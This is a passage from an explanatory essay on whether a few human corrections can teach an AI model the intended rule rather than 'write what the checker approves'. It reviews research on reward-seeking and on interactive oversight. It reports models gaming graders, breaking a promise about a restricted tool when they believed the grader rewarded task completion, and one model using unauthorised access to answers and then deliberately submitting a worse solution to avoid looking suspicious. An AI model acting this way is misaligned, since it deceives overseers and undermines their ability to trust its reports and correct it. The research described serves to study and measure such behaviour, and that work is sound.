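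Suppose the assistant starts out 99% sure that it should write what is right, assumes the reviewer has a 5% chance of making a mistake on any given letter, and can predict her approval perfectly. Each mistaken correction then multiplies the odds of the approval rule by 1/0.05, or 20.

| Mistaken corrections so far | Probability of "write what the reviewer will approve" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 17% |
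| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 99% |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out her correct labels. Those labels also slightly favour the approval rule, because it assigns no probability to a slip. But the numbers show how a few consistent mistakes could outweigh a strong preference for the right rule.

A lawyer can rule out "write what this reviewer will approve" by labelling a few of the letters that the reviewer misjudges. But those labels also fit "write what the person checking will approve", because the lawyer is the person checking those letters.

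In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study this rule in models trained by reinforcement learning, where a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's answers. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They also mention an older example of a model learning the wrong thing from correct behaviour. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

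Moving the coin exposes that mistake. It is harder to do the equivalent for a grader, because a model that anticipates the grader correctly gets a high score wherever the coin is. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore left the task alone and changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
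2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

If f is a style, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over those of users. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences. In early tests with only one preference, models assumed that other people shared it, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please users. Stating the preferences in the prompt also works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and wrote the code that users preferred.

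The method passed a check on three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Similar training changed Kimi K2.5's average gap much less.

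They then tested saved copies from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the run, though the trend varied between sets. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

The fuller version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

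| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy would look very honest to anyone who tested it while it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A reviewer who checks letters has a similar problem. If the assistant behaves well because it expects her to check, her sample shows how it treats letters she might read, and it may treat the rest differently.

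These results come from an older model without the safety training that a released model gets, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. In an independent attempt to repeat the experiment, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared copies of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's, so both results could be right, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

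Other evidence suggests that current models take into account who is checking. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos, after gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An outlier finder would do little to catch such an error. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists more common examples, such as writing code that passes only the known tests or playing down problems in a report. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to.

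### Why more varied corrections may not help

One wrong-address letter eliminated the late-payment rule, and a wider range of letters would eliminate many other rules that are too narrow. But it would not eliminate "write what the person checking will approve," because that rule fits every kind of letter.

Variety might even favour this rule. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

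Suppose the company trains its assistant on 50 kinds of task. A trick such as cutting apologies from letters about bills earns approval in one of them, so about a fiftieth of the training reinforces it. Working out what the checker wants earns approval in all 50, and training on each task strengthens it for the other 49.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, describes a simple model of this process. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the kind that earns more reward becomes more common. Both kinds improve with practice, and the improvement partly carries over to similar environments. In simulations, reasoning about reward could start out very rare and still take over if the training was varied enough, though it needed more variety the rarer it was at the start.

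That result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. The post calls these assumptions unrealistic. One reader objected that drives suited to a particular task may make the best strategies for it easier to find. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

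The arithmetic objection matters for the letter assistant, because "write what is right" also works across all 50 tasks. Variety should favor both general rules over narrow tricks, but it doesn't determine which of the two the assistant learns. That probably depends on how common each rule is at the start and how often the checker misjudges letters. If she approves wrong letters in many of the 50 tasks, the approval rule earns more reward.

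Developers may be able to estimate some of this before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how much advantage it has under the reward, to predict how it will change during training. Using both predicted the changes more accurately than using the starting frequency alone. The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduce unwanted habits, such as needless formatting. The letter company could similarly check whether drafts that quote the contract get more approval than drafts that don't. However, this works only for habits that somebody already suspects.

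### Asking for smaller judgements

The reviewer can't tell who was at fault in a contract dispute, but she can look up whether the company sent a reminder. A system could break the hard question into smaller questions like this, which she can check.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, do this for people who want a website but can't program. Such a user may not know what to ask for and can't check thousands of lines of code afterwards. Their system therefore asks questions before any coding starts and turns the answers into a requirements document, which describes what the website should do:

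1. The user makes a short request, such as a site for sharing recipes.
2. A language model divides the project into a tree of topics under five headings, including core functions, business rules and design.
3. For each topic at the end of a branch, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them. She can also answer "don't know" or "don't care".
4. The system summarises her answers, adds them to a running record of her preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
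5. When no topics remain, a model writes the document.

In one example, the user doesn't know how the site should moderate reviews, so the system instead asks whether she would prefer a relaxed site or a strict one.

To test the system, the researchers wrote requirements documents for real websites and treated each as what a user secretly wanted. A language model that could see this hidden document played the user. Another language model judged what share of the hidden requirements the finished document met, and that share is the score. The table gives the average scores for 37 test cases.

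| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's abstract reports a 54% improvement in alignment, which is Gemini's relative gain over free-form conversation (from 0.359 to 0.554) and the largest of the three gains. Gemini scored higher with no conversation than with free-form conversation, and its gain over that higher score is 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain over the coding tool was under 4%. The overall scores also differ from the plain averages of the scores for the five headings, which would put Gemini's gain over conversation at 31%.

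Scores from human judges rose less than scores from the language model. For websites built from the documents, the language model gave a score of 0.338 without questions and 0.656 with them. Human judges, who scored only the websites that worked, gave 0.453 without questions and 0.520 with them.

The simulated user also had the advantage of comparing each option with a complete description of what it wanted. Real people often don't have such a description. The researchers hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, but one person is too few to show how well others would do.

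Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding scores based on the hidden document raised it to 0.559, so most of the improvement depended on information beyond the user's answers.

They warn that the running record could amplify an early misunderstanding and that their system isn't meant for safety-critical work. The system also covers only the requirements, so a programmer or another model still has to check whether the code meets them.

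For the contract letters, small questions could work very well. "Did the company send a reminder?" has a definite answer in the company's records, and with that answer the assistant can decide all 1,000 cases correctly. But somebody has to know to ask it. If a language model writes the list of questions and leaves out reminders, the reviewer can answer every question correctly and still approve 100 wrong letters. It would be worth paying a lawyer to check the list, because one hour of the lawyer's time would improve every letter.

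### How far a few corrections can be trusted

Some researchers might say that the worry about wrong rules is out of date, because a capable model has already learned what an apology is for and has probably been trained on more contracts than the lawyer has read. Burns and colleagues argue more generally that a weak supervisor doesn't have to teach a strong model the task, only bring out what it has already learned. On many tasks in their experiments, prompting the largest models with five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. On this view, a correction mainly indicates which of the things the model can already do the reviewer wants, and one or two corrections may be enough.

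Current assistants give this view some support. Most people who correct one get roughly what they meant, and the strongest models tend to misapply stored preferences less often than weaker ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for an audience inside Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned".

However, the same post expresses great worry about future models. Good behaviour so far is compatible with more than one rule, such as doing what the reviewer intends or doing what she'll approve, and a more capable model is better at working out both. In the o3 run, more training made the model's honesty depend more on the grader.

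The two sides disagree more about the prior, meaning which rules the model favors before it sees any corrections, than about the corrections. Both can accept that three edits fit many rules. The optimists think a good model strongly prefers the intended rule, and they may be right about most everyday work. But the edits can't confirm this. The reviewer's approval can't confirm it either if the rival rule is to win her approval, because a model following that rule could also produce outputs she approves.

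How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. When a bad output does little harm, a capable model's guess will usually be good enough. When the harm is a thousand times the gain from a repair, more than 99.9% of the changes must be right, by the earlier formula. A reviewer who can't judge the outputs can't measure whether accuracy is that high, and even an expert would have to check about 3,000 random outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that it is.
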